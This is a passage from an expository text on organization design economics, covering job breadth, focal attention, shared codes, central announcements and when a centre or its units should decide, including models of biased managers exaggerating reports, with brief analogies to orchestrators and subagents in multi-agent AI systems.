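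### Rigid specialists or flexible generalists

The saving from bundling one more task, β(1 − p)r²σ², grows with r, and r grows with the number of tasks already in the job. Each task added to a job therefore increases the saving from adding the next. Unless labour costs rise fast enough to offset this, a moderately broad job can be worse than both a narrow one and a very broad one. This is why the first example jumps from six tasks to 12.

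Good communication is most useful to an organization whose workers depart a lot from the plan, and it lets them depart further. Dessein and Santos conclude that organizations tend to be one of two types. In the first, specialists follow rules and rarely talk to each other. In the second, workers have broad jobs and a lot of discretion, and they communicate often.

It is less obvious that broad jobs and good communication should go together, since a worker who does two tasks can coordinate them without a meeting. Bundling the tasks saves the resources spent on communication between them, but the better that communication already was, the less bundling can improve it. Dessein and Santos show that these two effects cancel out if the organization has chosen the best quality of communication. That leaves the effect on the worker's links with everyone else, who need to hear more from him because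 he now adapts more. If communication is worse than it should be, the argument fails, and broad jobs may serve as a substitute for communication.

Broad jobs can also reduce the work of communicating, by an amount that depends on what workers have to communicate. If 12 workers do one task each and each has to tell every other worker about his task, they send 132 messages. With four workers doing three tasks each, they send only 36. If most of the effort goes into getting to know each other, the number of pairs who have to do so falls from 66 to six. But a change to a camera's shutter may affect the body and the film mechanism differently. If workers have to discuss each such effect in a separate message, the number of messages falls only from 132 to 108.

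In an example with this last, least favourable kind of communication, the best design changes suddenly. When the cost parameter for communication is above 1.205, each worker should do one task, communicate little and stay close to the plan. Just below that value, the best design has six tasks per worker, perfect communication and full adaptation. Jobs become narrower again only when the parameter falls below 0.858. Because the change at 1.205 is abrupt, a firm that broadened its jobs a little without improving its communication might wrongly conclude that broad jobs don't work.

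Most of these results still hold if each task has only one action, as in the two-unit case, but the importance of adaptation no longer has a consistent effect. When φ is very large, workers do what suits their own tasks and ignore everyone else's, so bundling tasks helps little. In an example with 24 tasks, the best job size rises from one task to six as φ increases to about 114, then falls as φ increases further.

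Even a rigid organization can still respond to events if its managers revise the rules. *The Demand for Coordination* (Dessein and Santos, 2003), an earlier version of the same work, includes managers who update the guidelines that workers follow. In its model, a large managerial staff goes together with narrow jobs and little communication among workers.

### Which tasks should get the attention

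Dessein and colleagues dropped the assumption, used so far, that every message has the same chance of getting through, but kept the division of work fixed at one task per worker. The workers divide a total meeting time τ among the n tasks. If a task gets s units of meeting time, the other workers learn what its worker is doing with probability 1 − e^(−λs), where λ is the effectiveness of communication. The formula above gives the best response share for that task, with t = 1 and p equal to this probability.

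When time is scarce, it is better to divide it equally among a few *focal tasks* and give the others none than to spread it equally over all of them. This is true even if all the tasks are equally important and the first few minutes spent on a task do more good than later ones.

Attention and discretion increase each other's value. A worker who gets more attention from the others can adapt further without surprising them, and the further he adapts, the more they gain from hearing about it. A worker whom nobody listens to has to stay close to the plan, which makes him so predictable that listening to him would be a waste of time. An organization that divides attention equally can therefore do better by shifting some of it from some workers, who then adapt less, to others, who then adapt more. This stops being worthwhile when the workers receiving more attention have so much that a little more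 hardly helps.

Suppose λτ = 6 and the other numbers are the same as in the second example (12 tasks, φ = 3, β = 1, σ² = 2). Workers on tasks that get no attention should then pass on 21% of any change, however many focal tasks there are.

| Focal tasks | Chance that a focal worker's message gets through | Response share on focal tasks | Average loss per task, without labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|
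| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 4.03 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 4.08 |
| 12 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 4.14 |

In this example, three focal tasks give the smallest loss. Sharing attention equally among all 12 tasks raises the loss by less than 3%, and giving it all to a single task is worse. With twice as much attention, the best number of focal tasks would be six, and with four times as much, all 12 should share it equally.

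Dessein and colleagues give a simple condition for focus. If

(n − 1)βe^(−λτ/k) > φ

then the organization should have no more than k focal tasks. Since e^(−λτ/k) is the chance that a focal worker's message does not get through, the condition means that the focal workers' response share would be below one half. So if sharing the time among k tasks leaves their workers unable to pass on even half of what they learn, the organization should not add any more focal tasks, and the best number may be smaller than k. In the example, the condition limits the number of focal tasks to five, and the true optimum is three. The condition is only sufficient, and it relies on a mild form of diminishing returns. If the first moments of attention achieved nearly everything and later ones almost nothing, the case for focus would disappear.

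The best number of focal tasks falls as the organization grows, because each departure from the plan affects more people. A large organization may therefore listen to fewer of its members than a small one. Dessein and colleagues see this in start-ups that stop making decisions together as they grow.

When tasks differ in importance, only the most important should get attention, and the more important of those should get more. A task's rank can matter more than its importance, because a worker whose task slips just below the last one that gets attention can lose all his influence at once, even though the task has hardly changed. When all tasks are equally important, there is still a benefit to focusing on some of them, but it doesn't matter which ones the designer picks.

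### The language of the messages

Whether a message gets through depends both on how much time people spend on it and on whether sender and receiver use words in the same way. In *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2007) studied which technical language an organization should have if its members can learn only a limited one. An efficient language has precise words for frequent events and vague words for rare ones, but which events are frequent differs from unit to unit.

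Suppose there are four kinds of error, and people can reliably tell only two code words apart. Someone who hears a word has to check for every kind of error that it covers. In the first team, 70% of errors are of kind 1, and each of the other kinds accounts for 10%. Its best code has one word for kind 1 and another for the remaining three, which requires 1.6 checks on average. The second team has the same problem with kind 4, so it reserves a word for that. If the two teams have to share a code, the best they can do overall is to let each word cover two kinds of error, which always requires two checks. The teams can now understand each other, but each needs 25% more checks to deal with its own errors. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

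In an earlier draft, *Codes in Organizations*, Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2003) concluded that this cost sharply limits how many services an organization can usefully integrate. As an intermediate solution, units can keep their own languages while a manager translates between them. In terms of the response share, separate languages make p high within a unit and low between units. Workers can then adapt freely in matters that concern only their own unit, but unless a translator is available, they should stay close to the plan wherever another unit depends on them.

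Copies of one language model start with the same vocabulary, so they probably have less trouble with this than two departments would. They can still invent names as they work, and the crash over `edit_file` came from a new name that only one of the two agents used.

### What the centre should tell the units

In these models, workers discover information and the problem is how to share it with the others. Sometimes the centre knows first, for instance because headquarters has analysed sales records from every market. Tamura (2025), in *Information Design for Adaptive Organizations*, asks how much the centre should then pass on. Workers in this model know nothing about local conditions until the centre makes a public announcement, and the centre decides beforehand what kind of information it will contain.

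The centre would have little reason to withhold information from workers who shared its aims exactly, but some workers may not care whether their work fits with other people's. If neither unit in the two-unit loss from the previous section gives any weight to coordination, each does whatever it believes suits its own conditions.

- If the centre announces both units' conditions, both adapt fully, and the expected loss is 4δσ².
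- If it announces only the average of the two, both units move to that average. Their actions match, and the remaining adaptation loss is σ².
- If it announces nothing, both stay at the plan, and the loss is 2σ².

Announcing the average is always better than silence, and it is better than announcing everything if δ is above one quarter. Earlier, when the only alternative to full adaptation was the old plan, the plan was better only if δ was above one half. The average works as an updated plan, which lets the units respond to what they have in common without moving apart.

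Tamura proves that the best announcement always includes the average, however many workers there are and whichever of them need to coordinate. The centre should reveal everything if β, the importance of coordination, is at most 1/(2n). As β increases, the number of separate facts it should announce stays the same or falls.

How much the centre should announce also depends on which workers already want to coordinate with each other. If every worker cares about matching every other, the centre should announce everything, even though each still ignores the losses his choices cause the others. Withholding information helps only if some of the workers whom the centre needs to match have no reason of their own to do so.

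For example, suppose a firm has two departments of six people. Members of each department try to coordinate with each other but ignore the other department, while the firm benefits equally from coordination between any two people. By Tamura's formula, once β is above 1/24, the centre should stop announcing how average conditions differ between the departments, because this information would make the departments act less alike. It can still announce how conditions vary within each department until β reaches 1/12. Above 1/12, it should announce only the overall average.

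If all 12 people instead want to fit in only with one central colleague, and β is above 1/22, the centre should announce that colleague's conditions and the average of everyone else's. The result resembles a focal task because one person's conditions influence what everyone does, but the cause is different. In the model of Dessein and colleagues, the centre would like everyone to know everything, but there is too little time. Communication takes no time or effort in Tamura's model, but the centre withholds some facts because the workers would use them badly.

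Tamura assumes that the centre can't control what workers tell each other, and so considers only public announcements. If the centre could stop workers from sharing what it told them, it might do better by telling each of them something different. An orchestrator is well placed to do this, because it writes each subagent's instructions separately and the harness determines whether subagents can exchange messages.

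## Placing the decision at the centre or with the units

Workers who have learned something about their own tasks can report it to a centre that decides for everybody, or they can tell each other and each make their own decision. Suppose again that they share the same goal, so they have no reason to mislead anyone, though they still can't communicate everything they know. The centre may know more about the team as a whole, while each worker still knows more about their own task, so we can't choose between the two arrangements just by asking which side is better informed.

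### What a message leaves out

In the two-unit case, after a message about unit 1's local conditions, the receiver knows one part of them but not the rest. The unknown part accounts for a fraction S of the variance (the residual variance share). Both arrangements handle the known part equally well, because the actions can respond to it as they would under full information. The loss from the known part is A = 2δ/(1 + 4δ) per unit of variance.

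The arrangements differ in how they handle the part of local conditions that the centre doesn't know. The centre can't respond to this part, so it does no better here than a fixed plan, with a loss of 1 per unit of variance. A unit knows this part of its own conditions but can't expect the other unit to adjust to it. Like a unit without messages, it should therefore respond by 1/(1 + 2δ), which gives a loss of 2δ/(1 + 2δ) per unit of variance.

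Adding the two parts gives the expected losses, as fractions of the total variance 2σ²:

Centre: A + (1 − A)S

Units: A + BS, where B = 4δ²/((1 + 2δ)(1 + 4δ))

The general formulas of Alonso and colleagues (2008) reduce to these two when each manager values both divisions equally. B is always smaller than 1 − A, so the units do better than the centre if their messages to each other are as good as their reports to the centre would be. They can do whatever the centre would do with the same messages, then correct for what the messages left out.

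In the batch example with δ = 1, the first worker's data source would run best with batches of 200 records, but anyone reading its message would estimate 150. The second worker's source is exactly as planned, and everyone knows it. A centre would order batches of 130 and 120, for a total loss of 5,500. If the workers decide for themselves, they choose 147 and 120, and the loss is about 4,700. The first worker starts from the centre's 130 and adds a third of the 50-record difference between the best batch size and the estimate.

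The centre therefore needs better messages than the units do. Writing S_C for the residual share after reports to the centre and S_U for the share after messages between units, the centre wins only if

S_C < S_U · 4δ²/(1 + 2δ)²

| Need for coordination (δ) | Centre's loss, S = ½ | Units' loss, S = ½ | Highest S_C at which the centre wins, as a fraction of S_U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
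| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Suppose messages between units leave 60% of the variance unknown. If δ = 1, a central decision is worthwhile only when reports to the centre leave less than 27% unknown. If δ = 5, it is worthwhile even when they leave just under 50% unknown.

Even a centre with much better reports need not make the final decision. It could send each unit a proposed action and let the unit adjust it by 1/(1 + 2δ) of whatever the centre had missed. The loss would then be A + BS_C, which is lower than under a central decision unless the reports are perfect. Good reports are therefore a reason to send information through the centre, but not enough reason to make its instructions binding. The reasons to make them binding are the same ones that favoured a fixed plan earlier, such as units that over-respond or act erratically.

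Itoh (1988), in *Information Structures, Task Structures, and Coordination Systems*, rules out this mixed arrangement by assumption. In his model, a top manager either collects reports and gives orders or leaves the decisions to two shop managers. Neither shop manager can infer from an order what the other has observed. If they could, he notes, they would recalculate the best decision for themselves, and orders would have no role. The assumption may be fair for a busy shop floor, but an orchestrator can easily include its reasons with an instruction.

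### Whether the sender knows what got through

These formulas assume that senders know what receivers have learned. In the batch example, the first worker knew that the second had estimated 150, so it could predict that the second would move to 120. Alonso and colleagues (2015) make a similar assumption and conjecture that the case for centralization would be stronger without it.

The two-unit case supports them. If normally distributed noise distorts each message and the sender never finds out how, each unit should respond to its own conditions by the fraction (1 + 2δ)/(1 + 4δ + 4δ²S), and the loss is one minus this fraction. With δ = 5 and messages that leave a tenth of the variance unknown (S = 0.1), the units' loss is 0.65, but it would be 0.52 if each knew what the other had understood. A centre with equally noisy reports has a loss of 0.53.

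So the centre can now do better than the units even when its messages are no better than theirs. This happens whenever S is below 1 − (1 + 4δ)/(4δ²), which requires δ to be more than about 1.2. The limit is 0.44 when δ = 2 and 0.79 when δ = 5. If the centre misreads a report, it uses the same misreading for both actions, so they still fit each other. Two units may act on different readings, and when coordination matters a great deal, even a small misunderstanding causes a large loss.

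This makes confirmations valuable. If receivers repeat back what they understood, and the reply is clear, the units regain their advantage at equal message quality. But confirmation only helps if the sender acts on it. Agent A, for example, had a clear reply from agent B, and the `edit_file` crash still happened.

### Counting the links

If n units work through a centre, they need 2n links, half for reports and half for instructions. If every unit shares its findings directly with every other unit, they need n(n − 1). Direct exchange therefore needs fewer links for two units (two instead of four), the same number for three, and more for 20 (380 instead of 40). Itoh's count is more favourable to the centre because he includes only the reports. For a team of four, he counts four channels through the centre and 12 for direct exchange.

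A team of 20 units with a fixed amount of reading time could therefore spend more than nine times as long on each message if the units worked through a centre. Using a centre saves total effort, but it doesn't make the work finish sooner. The centre has to read 20 reports, whereas each unit in a direct exchange reads 19 messages, and the units can all read at the same time.

The advantage that the centre needs in message quality also changes with the size of the team. How it changes depends on what happens to the need for coordination as units are added, if we assume again that senders know what receivers learned. Suppose that every pair of units has the same coordination loss as the original two. The centre then wins if S_C/S_U is below

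4δ²(n − 1)/((1 + 2δ)(1 + 2δ(n − 1)))

With δ = 1, this limit rises from 0.44 for two units to 0.57 for four and 0.65 for 20. A team whose members must all use one file format is an example, because each new member adds to everyone's need to match.

Now suppose instead that each unit's total need for coordination stays the same but is spread over more partners. The limit becomes

4δ²/((1 + 2δ)(n − 1 + 2δ))

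and with δ = 1 it falls to 0.27 for four units and 0.06 for 20. The partners' unexpected moves largely cancel out, so a unit loses little by not hearing about them. A large team is therefore not automatically a reason for central decisions, even though it makes direct exchange much more laborious.

### How a less informed centre can adapt better

Alonso and colleagues (2015) assume from the start that headquarters has breadth of information and the division managers have depth. They suggest that this can happen because people benefit from specializing in what they learn, or because division managers find it harder to talk to each other than to headquarters. (It can also result from strategic reports.)

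The firm has two divisions, and each decides how much to produce. One division's output affects the other's costs. It may lower them if, for instance, both use a part that becomes cheaper to make in large numbers, or raise them if, for instance, both need the same support staff. Every manager wants to maximize the whole firm's profit.

Suppose greater output by one division lowers the other's costs, and demand rises in market 1. Division 1 should produce more even if division 2 changes nothing, which is *autonomous adaptation*. Division 1's increase lowers division 2's costs, so division 2 should produce more too. That lowers division 1's costs and justifies a further increase there. These additional changes are *coordinated adaptation*.

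Let t be the change in one division's best output for each unit of change in the other's. Division 1's further increase is then t²/(1 − t²) times its initial one. This is a third when t = 0.5 and nearly 1.8 when t = 0.8. In the second case, most of the right response to a purely local event depends on the other division responding too. Even a manager who knows everything about his own market can't achieve the full response if the other manager doesn't know about the event.

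Autonomous adaptation requires depth of information and coordinated adaptation requires breadth. Let V_d be the variance that remains unknown to a division manager about his own market, V_b the variance that remains unknown to him about the other market, and V the variance that remains unknown to headquarters about either. Headquarters does better than the two division managers if

t²/(1 − t²) > (V − V_d)/(V_b − V)

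If the division managers know their own markets perfectly, this simplifies to V < t²V_b. The rule from the two-unit case has the same form. In that case, a unit changed its action by 2δ/(1 + 2δ) times the change it expected in the other's action, and the square of that fraction set the standard for the centre's messages.

If each manager knows his own market perfectly and nothing about the other, and headquarters can explain half the variance in each, then headquarters knows less about each market than its manager does. It still does better when t is above 0.71, because it can change both outputs together.

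One division manager could also make both decisions. He would adapt very well to his own market and poorly to the other. Headquarters would make both decisions better than he would if V_b − V is greater than V − V_d, whatever the value of t. When division managers know their own markets perfectly, this means that headquarters must have less than half as much uncertainty about a market as the other division's manager has. If this condition fails and the link is strong enough (t² above one half), one division should decide for both. For a team of agents, this suggests letting one subagent set a shared interface if the orchestrator has only skimmed the files.

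In the model used by Alonso and colleagues (2015), stronger competition can cause a firm to centralize, but never to decentralize. Writers on management often argue the opposite, because competition makes it more important to react to local conditions. More price-sensitive customers do make adaptation more valuable in the model, but they also increase t. Each division's best output becomes more sensitive to costs, and therefore to what the other division does. The paper's example is Unilever, whose operating companies were very independent until 1999, when it began repeatedly moving authority to the centre. Its chief executive said the company needed global scale in more competitive markets. This is one company's account of its own decisions, so it illustrates the argument but doesn't test it.

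### Volatility and the information gap

In the comparisons between central and local decisions so far, volatility has not affected who should decide. Every loss in the two-unit case is a multiple of σ², so doubling the variance doubles the losses under both arrangements. In the model of Alonso and colleagues (2015), the ranking depends on t and on the ratio of two differences in knowledge. If all the managers miss the same fractions of the variance as before, greater volatility multiplies both differences by the same factor, which widens the gap between the arrangements without changing which is better.

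Volatility can change the ranking of the arrangements only if they also differ in something that doesn't grow with the variance. *Coordination and Organization Design* (Dessein, Lo and Minami, 2021) includes one such difference, the cost of carrying out a task. Headquarters may do some tasks, such as training, more cheaply because it can do them for everyone at once, while a department may do others more cheaply because it already does related work.

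In their model, a department manager always observes the local conditions that affect a task, and the general manager observes them with probability q. If the department manager decides, messages to the other departments get through with probability p, as in the model of Dessein and Santos. If the general manager decides, everyone coordinates perfectly. Suppose, for now, that department managers care about the whole organization. The best response share is then the one from Dessein and Santos's model, with a weight of 1 on adaptation:

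r = 1/(1 + β(1 − p))

where β is now the total importance of coordinating this task with the others. The expected loss is (1 − r)σ². A general manager who observes the conditions can adapt fully, and one who doesn't has to stay at the plan, so the expected loss from a central decision is (1 − q)σ².

Let R be the extra cost of having headquarters carry out the task, which is negative if headquarters is cheaper. The department should decide if

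R ≥ σ²(q − r)

Leaving costs aside, the centre is better if q, its chance of learning about a change, is greater than r, the share of the change that the department would adjust for. Volatility therefore favours discretion when the need for coordination is low enough that r is greater than q, and a central decision when it is high enough that r is less than q.

For example, let q be one half and suppose departments can't communicate with each other (p = 0). A loosely connected task with β = ¼ has r = 0.8. If headquarters can do it for 0.6 less, headquarters should keep the task while σ² is below 2 and delegate it above that. A tightly connected task with β = 4 has r = 0.2. If the department can do it for 0.6 less, the department should have the task while σ² is below 2, and headquarters should take over above that. In both cases, the cheaper side does the work when conditions are calm, and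 the side that adapts better takes over as they become more volatile.

A wider *information gap*, 1 − q, always favours discretion, because the centre's loss rises as it becomes less likely to learn about local conditions, while the department's loss doesn't change. In the tightly connected task, the volatility at which the centre should take over rises from 2 to 12 when q falls from one half to one quarter.

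Local volatility is different from an information gap between the centre and its units, though people often describe both as uncertainty. A sudden rise in the number of foreign tourists makes a shop's sales volatile, but the store manager may know about it as soon as the department managers do. According to Dessein and colleagues (2021), the only effect of turbulence in the model of Aghion and colleagues (2017) is to widen the information gap, by making it harder for the centre to learn what is happening. Dessein and colleagues tested their own predictions on department managers at a large Japanese retailer.

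The result for tightly connected tasks holds only if the centre is better at coordination. If a decision by the general manager were as likely to get lost as one by a department manager, the general manager would also have to hold back, and the expected loss would be (1 − qr)σ², which is never less than the department's. So if the centre knows only some of what the department knows, and explains its decisions no better, its only possible advantage is lower costs.

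### Decisions that arrive late

A worker's report can be out of date by the time the centre acts on it. *Horizontal vs. Vertical Information Structure of the Firm* (Aoki, 1986) includes this problem in a comparison of two ways to run a factory. In the vertical structure, management coordinates the shops but has a limited ability to monitor and respond to events on the shop floor. In the horizontal structure, the shops coordinate production without collecting the information in one place, and they get better at solving problems with experience.

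Delay raises the centre's residual variance share, S_C. Suppose the centre receives perfect reports, but by the time it acts, conditions have a correlation of 0.8 with what the reports described. The reports then explain 64% of the variance, so S_C is 0.36. If δ = 1 and the units can't exchange messages, the centre still does better because S_C is below the limit of 0.44. If the correlation drops to 0.7, S_C rises to 0.51 and the units do better.

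Aoki (1987), in *A New Paradigm of Work Organization*, described a Japanese car factory that produced 32,100 varieties of car in three months of 1978, averaging 11 cars of each. He argued that central control suffers in such a factory because messages pick up errors and instructions take time to arrive. Central control may also fail to use what the shops know about the quality of parts or a delayed delivery.

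Japanese car makers responded with the *kanban* system. A central office still drew up a tentative production schedule, perhaps every two weeks. The final assembly line then sent order cards a few times a day to the shops that supplied it directly, and those shops sent their own cards to their suppliers. Aoki called this "semi-horizontal" because the shops made their adjustments within a central plan. Each shop deals only with its immediate neighbours in the production process, so by Itoh's count four shops need six channels instead of the 12 needed for a full exchange.

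Aoki's view that volatile markets favour horizontal coordination is compatible with Dessein and colleagues' finding that volatility favours the centre when tasks are tightly connected, because Aoki was describing markets in which demand shifts quickly and central instructions arrive late. Those conditions widen the information gap as well as raising the variance. Itoh, who set out to formalize Aoki's view, calls an environment more volatile if it is more uncertain, if coordination within each shop matters less, and if the top manager's reading time is more costly. The last two changes favour horizontal coordination by themselves. When Itoh compares the hierarchy with shop managers who share responsibility for both shops, greater uncertainty alone doesn't change which is better.

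Itoh also found that when the two shops depend on each other very strongly, specialists who each run one shop always do worse than the hierarchy. The managers can do better than the hierarchy only if they work jointly in both shops and, in highly uncertain conditions, can both understand what is happening in each. This overlap helps them predict each other's decisions, but the firm has to pay to train them in more than one area.

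Horizontal coordination may also need time to become effective. In Aoki's 1986 model, management knows the production technology completely from the start, while the shops understand only part of it and learn the rest through experience. According to the summary of the result in *Horizontal vs. vertical information structure of the firm* (Garcìa Veiga, 2016), horizontal coordination has the advantage only if the shops start with a certain ability to recognize problems. How quickly the technology becomes obsolete also matters, because it determines how long the shops' experience remains useful. A subagent copy that starts every job with an empty context gains nothing from earlier jobs unless the harness saves what previous copies learned.

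## Allowing for units that favour their own part

In the cases so far, messages were poor because time was scarce or words were ambiguous. A manager whose bonus depends on his own division may also send a poor message because an accurate one would work against him. Alonso and colleagues (2008) put such managers into the two-unit case and asked who should then make the decisions.

Each manager gives a weight of λ to his own division's results and 1 − λ to the other's. The weight λ, called the *own-unit bias*, runs from ½, for a manager who values both divisions equally, to 1, for one who cares only about his own. (λ had a different meaning in the earlier model of meeting time.) Headquarters wants the highest combined results. The two divisions' local conditions are independent of each other, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range centred on the plan.

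A firm could remove the bias by rewarding each manager equally for both divisions' results. Alonso and colleagues say it would always do this if it could simply choose λ. But managers also have to work hard for their own divisions, and tying their rewards to those divisions' results gives them a reason to.

### Biased units without messages

The bias changes the weight on adaptation but not the weight on coordination. Unit 1 counts its own adaptation loss λ times. It counts its own coordination loss λ times and the other unit's 1 − λ times, and since these two losses are equal, they add up to one full coordination loss. Its best response is therefore

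d₁ = (λθ₁ + δE[d₂]) / (λ + δ)

Without messages, the response share is r = λ/(λ + δ). This equals the earlier 1/(1 + 2δ) when λ is ½ and rises to 1/(1 + δ) when the unit is entirely selfish. Suppose δ = 1 and a worker uses batches of 100, but its data source would run best with batches of 200. An entirely selfish worker increases its batch size to 150, when it should increase it to 133.

A selfish unit still limits how far it adapts, because a mismatch hurts its own results too. At worst, it acts like an unselfish unit that underestimates the need for coordination by half. The loss from two selfish units is 1 − 1/(1 + δ)² times the fixed plan's loss of 2σ². This fraction is below 1 however large δ is, so the fixed plan is never better. With δ = 1, the fraction is 0.75, compared with 0.67 for unselfish units.

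### Why managers exaggerate

Messages in this model are *cheap talk*, meaning that sending one has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, commits nobody to anything, and can't be checked. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced the standard model of such messages in 1982. The firm can commit only to who decides, so headquarters does whatever looks best for the firm after receiving the messages, and everyone knows that it will.

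Suppose that δ = 1, λ = 0.75, the first worker's best batch size is 200, and the second worker's conditions are exactly as planned. A centre that knows this will order batches of 160 from the first worker and 140 from the second. The first worker would like both numbers to be higher. If it could convince the centre that its best batch size was 229, the centre would order 177 and 151. That would suit the first worker better but raise the total loss from 4,000 to about 4,500.

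The first worker has a similar temptation if the two workers decide for themselves. If the second worker learned the truth, it would move only to 136, because it favours its own module too. The first worker would like the second to believe that the best size was 274, because the second would then move to 163.

Let b be the fraction by which a sender would like the receiver to overestimate how far conditions are from the plan. For reports to the centre and messages between units, it is

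b_C = (2λ − 1)δ / (λ + δ)

b_U = (2λ − 1)(λ + δ) / (λ(1 − λ) + δ)

b_U and b_C are zero when λ is ½ and grow as λ rises. For any λ above ½, b_U is larger than b_C. The centre wants what is best for both divisions, so a manager has less reason to mislead it than to mislead a colleague who favours his own division.

As the need for coordination, δ, rises, reports to the centre get worse and messages between units get better. The centre pulls both actions closer to a compromise, so each manager has more reason to exaggerate how unusual his own situation is. Between units, the receiver becomes more willing to follow the sender, who then has less need to exaggerate. Both temptations to exaggerate approach 2λ − 1 as δ grows.

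### How much a vague message conveys

The centre can't correct for exaggeration by scaling every report down, because managers would respond by exaggerating more. But they can still credibly report the rough range their local conditions fall in.

In the batch example, suppose the best size could be anything from 0 to 200. With δ = 1 and λ = 0.75, the first worker can tell the centre that its best size is between 136 and 200, or between 113 and 136, or between 105 and 113, and so on, with the intervals getting narrower towards the planned 100. The intervals below 100 mirror these. If the centre hears "136 to 200", it assumes the middle, 168.

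Workers choose the correct interval only if the boundaries are in the right places. A worker whose best size is 136 would like the centre to believe 146. The two nearest messages would make the centre believe 124 or 168, which are equally far from 146, so the worker doesn't mind which it sends. Workers whose best size is above 136 prefer the higher message, and those below 136 prefer the lower one. In general, each interval must be wider than the previous one by 4b times the distance from the plan to the boundary between the two intervals.

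In the most informative case, each boundary is x times as far from the plan as the one before, where x + 1/x = 2 + 4b. Averaging the variance that remains within the intervals gives the residual variance share:

S = (x − 1)² / (4(x² + x + 1)) = b / (3 + 4b)

The last step divides the top and bottom by x and substitutes 2 + 4b for x + 1/x.

If b is zero, S is zero and the manager reveals everything. As b grows without limit, S approaches one quarter, and the manager reveals only whether conditions are above or below the plan. So exaggeration never hides more than a quarter of the variance in this model. That ceiling depends on all conditions within the range being equally likely. The formula also depends on people settling on the most informative way of communicating, but they could settle on another, including one where everybody ignores every message.

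### Who should decide

The centre's loss has the same form as before, A + (1 − A)S_C, where A = 2δ/(1 + 4δ) is the loss with full information. The units' loss is A_U + B_U·S_U, where

A_U = 2δ(λ² + δ) / (λ + 2δ)²

B_U = δ²(4λ³ + 6λ²δ + 2δ² − λ²) / ((λ + δ)²(λ + 2δ)²)

A_U is greater than A whenever λ is above ½, because biased units would decide badly even if they knew everything. The results below are for λ = 0.75, with losses as fractions of 2σ².

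| Need for coordination (δ) | S_C, reports to the centre | S_U, messages between units | Centre's loss | Units' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.158 | 0.151 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.368 | 0.371 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.441 | 0.448 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.524 | 0.529 |

If the bias is only 0.55 and δ = 1, the order reverses, and the units' loss (0.410) is slightly lower than the centre's (0.412).

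Alonso and colleagues prove a general result, their Proposition 5, for biases above ½ and any positive need for coordination:

- If λ is below 17/28 (about 0.61), the units do better than the centre, however important coordination is.
- If δ is below about 0.193, the units do better whatever their bias.
- If λ is at least 17/28 and δ is above 0.193, the centre does better once the bias exceeds a limit that falls as δ rises.

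That limit is about 0.71 when δ is 0.5, 0.66 when it is 1, and 0.62 when it is 5. A manager with λ = 17/28 gives his own division's results about one and a half times as much weight as the other's. So the result is not limited to managers who are nearly unselfish.

Surprisingly, units with a mild bias should keep control of their decisions even when coordination is extremely important. A small bias shifts their decisions only slightly, and a slight error adds almost no loss near the minimum of a smooth loss function. The loss from vague messages is proportional to the bias, so it is the larger of the two when the bias is small.

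Under the rule from the previous section, the centre does better only if S_C/S_U is below 4δ²/(1 + 2δ)². For a very small bias, the formulas above give a ratio of (4δ² + δ)/(1 + 2δ)², which is above that limit for any positive δ. Managers tell the centre more than they tell each other, but not by enough to meet the condition.

The differences are small, though. With δ = 1, choosing the wrong arrangement adds less than 2% to the loss at a bias of 0.75 and less than 0.5% at 0.55. Even if the managers are completely selfish, the loss is 0.46 when the centre decides and 0.50 when the units do, a gap close to the centre's largest relative advantage in this model. Reducing the bias helps more than changing who decides. If selfish managers came to value both divisions equally, the loss would be 0.40 under either arrangement.

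Two companies seem to have discovered this independently. Before 1918, division managers at General Motors had contracts that gave them a share of their own division's profits, regardless of how the rest of the corporation did. The company later introduced a bonus plan that also rewarded contributions to the whole, and Sloan thought it had played "almost as big a role" as the committees in making decentralization work. In the early 1990s, BP's exploration division split itself into almost 50 business units, whose leaders at first concentrated on their own results. BP then set up groups for them to exchange ideas, and began to promote people partly for helping other units. Both companies changed rewards and communication together, so we can't tell from their histories how much each change achieved.

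### A centre that can bind itself

The case for letting units decide assumes that the centre can't commit to how it will use their reports. If it could, it could promise to make the same decisions the units would have made, and so do at least as well as they would. Alonso and colleagues note that research which allows such commitments always finds centralization at least as good as decentralization.

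A simple commitment can be enough, such as a promise by the centre to take every report at face value. The managers then overstate their conditions by b_C, and the centre's loss is A + (1 − A)b_C². This loss is lower than with vague but carefully interpreted messages if b_C is below one quarter. With δ = 1 and λ = 0.55, the managers overstate by 6%, and the loss is 0.402, which is lower than under either arrangement without the commitment. With λ = 0.75, they overstate by 29%, and the loss is 0.449, slightly higher than under both.

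A company can't easily make its executives take reports at face value, but a harness can apply a fixed formula to whatever subagents report. That would work for choosing batch sizes, but it is harder to see how it would work for designing an interface, where no formula turns reports into a decision.

### Unequal units

Everything so far assumes two equal units that decide at the same time. If one unit decides first and the other sees its choice, the first adapts more freely because it knows that the second will have to adjust. This gives the second more reason to exaggerate beforehand. Alonso and colleagues find that, for any bias above ½, the centre now does better if coordination is important enough, but for any given need for coordination, the units still do better if their bias is small enough.

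Rantakari's *Governing Adaptation* (2008) independently developed a very similar model in which divisions can differ in size, volatility and *dependency*, which is how much a division's results depend on coordination relative to adaptation. For example, a division that uses another's product as an input may need coordination more than its supplier, which can sell to anyone. In his main analysis, managers care only about their own divisions.

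When one division is less dependent than the other, its manager can do what suits him and leave the other manager to adjust, even when the other's need to adapt is just as important to the firm. Headquarters can correct this by making the less dependent division's decision itself and leaving the more dependent division to its own manager. This arrangement, called *partial centralization*, avoids most of the bias, and headquarters has to rely on reports for only one of the two decisions.

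Headquarters may instead do best to take over only the more dependent division, if coordination is almost all that matters to that division and it has little need to adapt. The manager who keeps his authority can then speak more openly, because he expects headquarters to accommodate him.

The firm can also let one manager decide for both divisions. Rantakari finds that, other things equal, this should be the manager who cares *less* about coordination. A selfish manager sets both decisions to suit himself, so they match anyway, but the firm loses the other division's adaptation. It should therefore give both decisions to the manager of the division whose adaptation matters more. In the two-unit case with equal units, the loss under a selfish manager is 2σ², the same as under the fixed plan. If the other unit's adaptation counted only a tenth as much, the loss would be 0.2σ², compared with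 1.1σ² under the plan.

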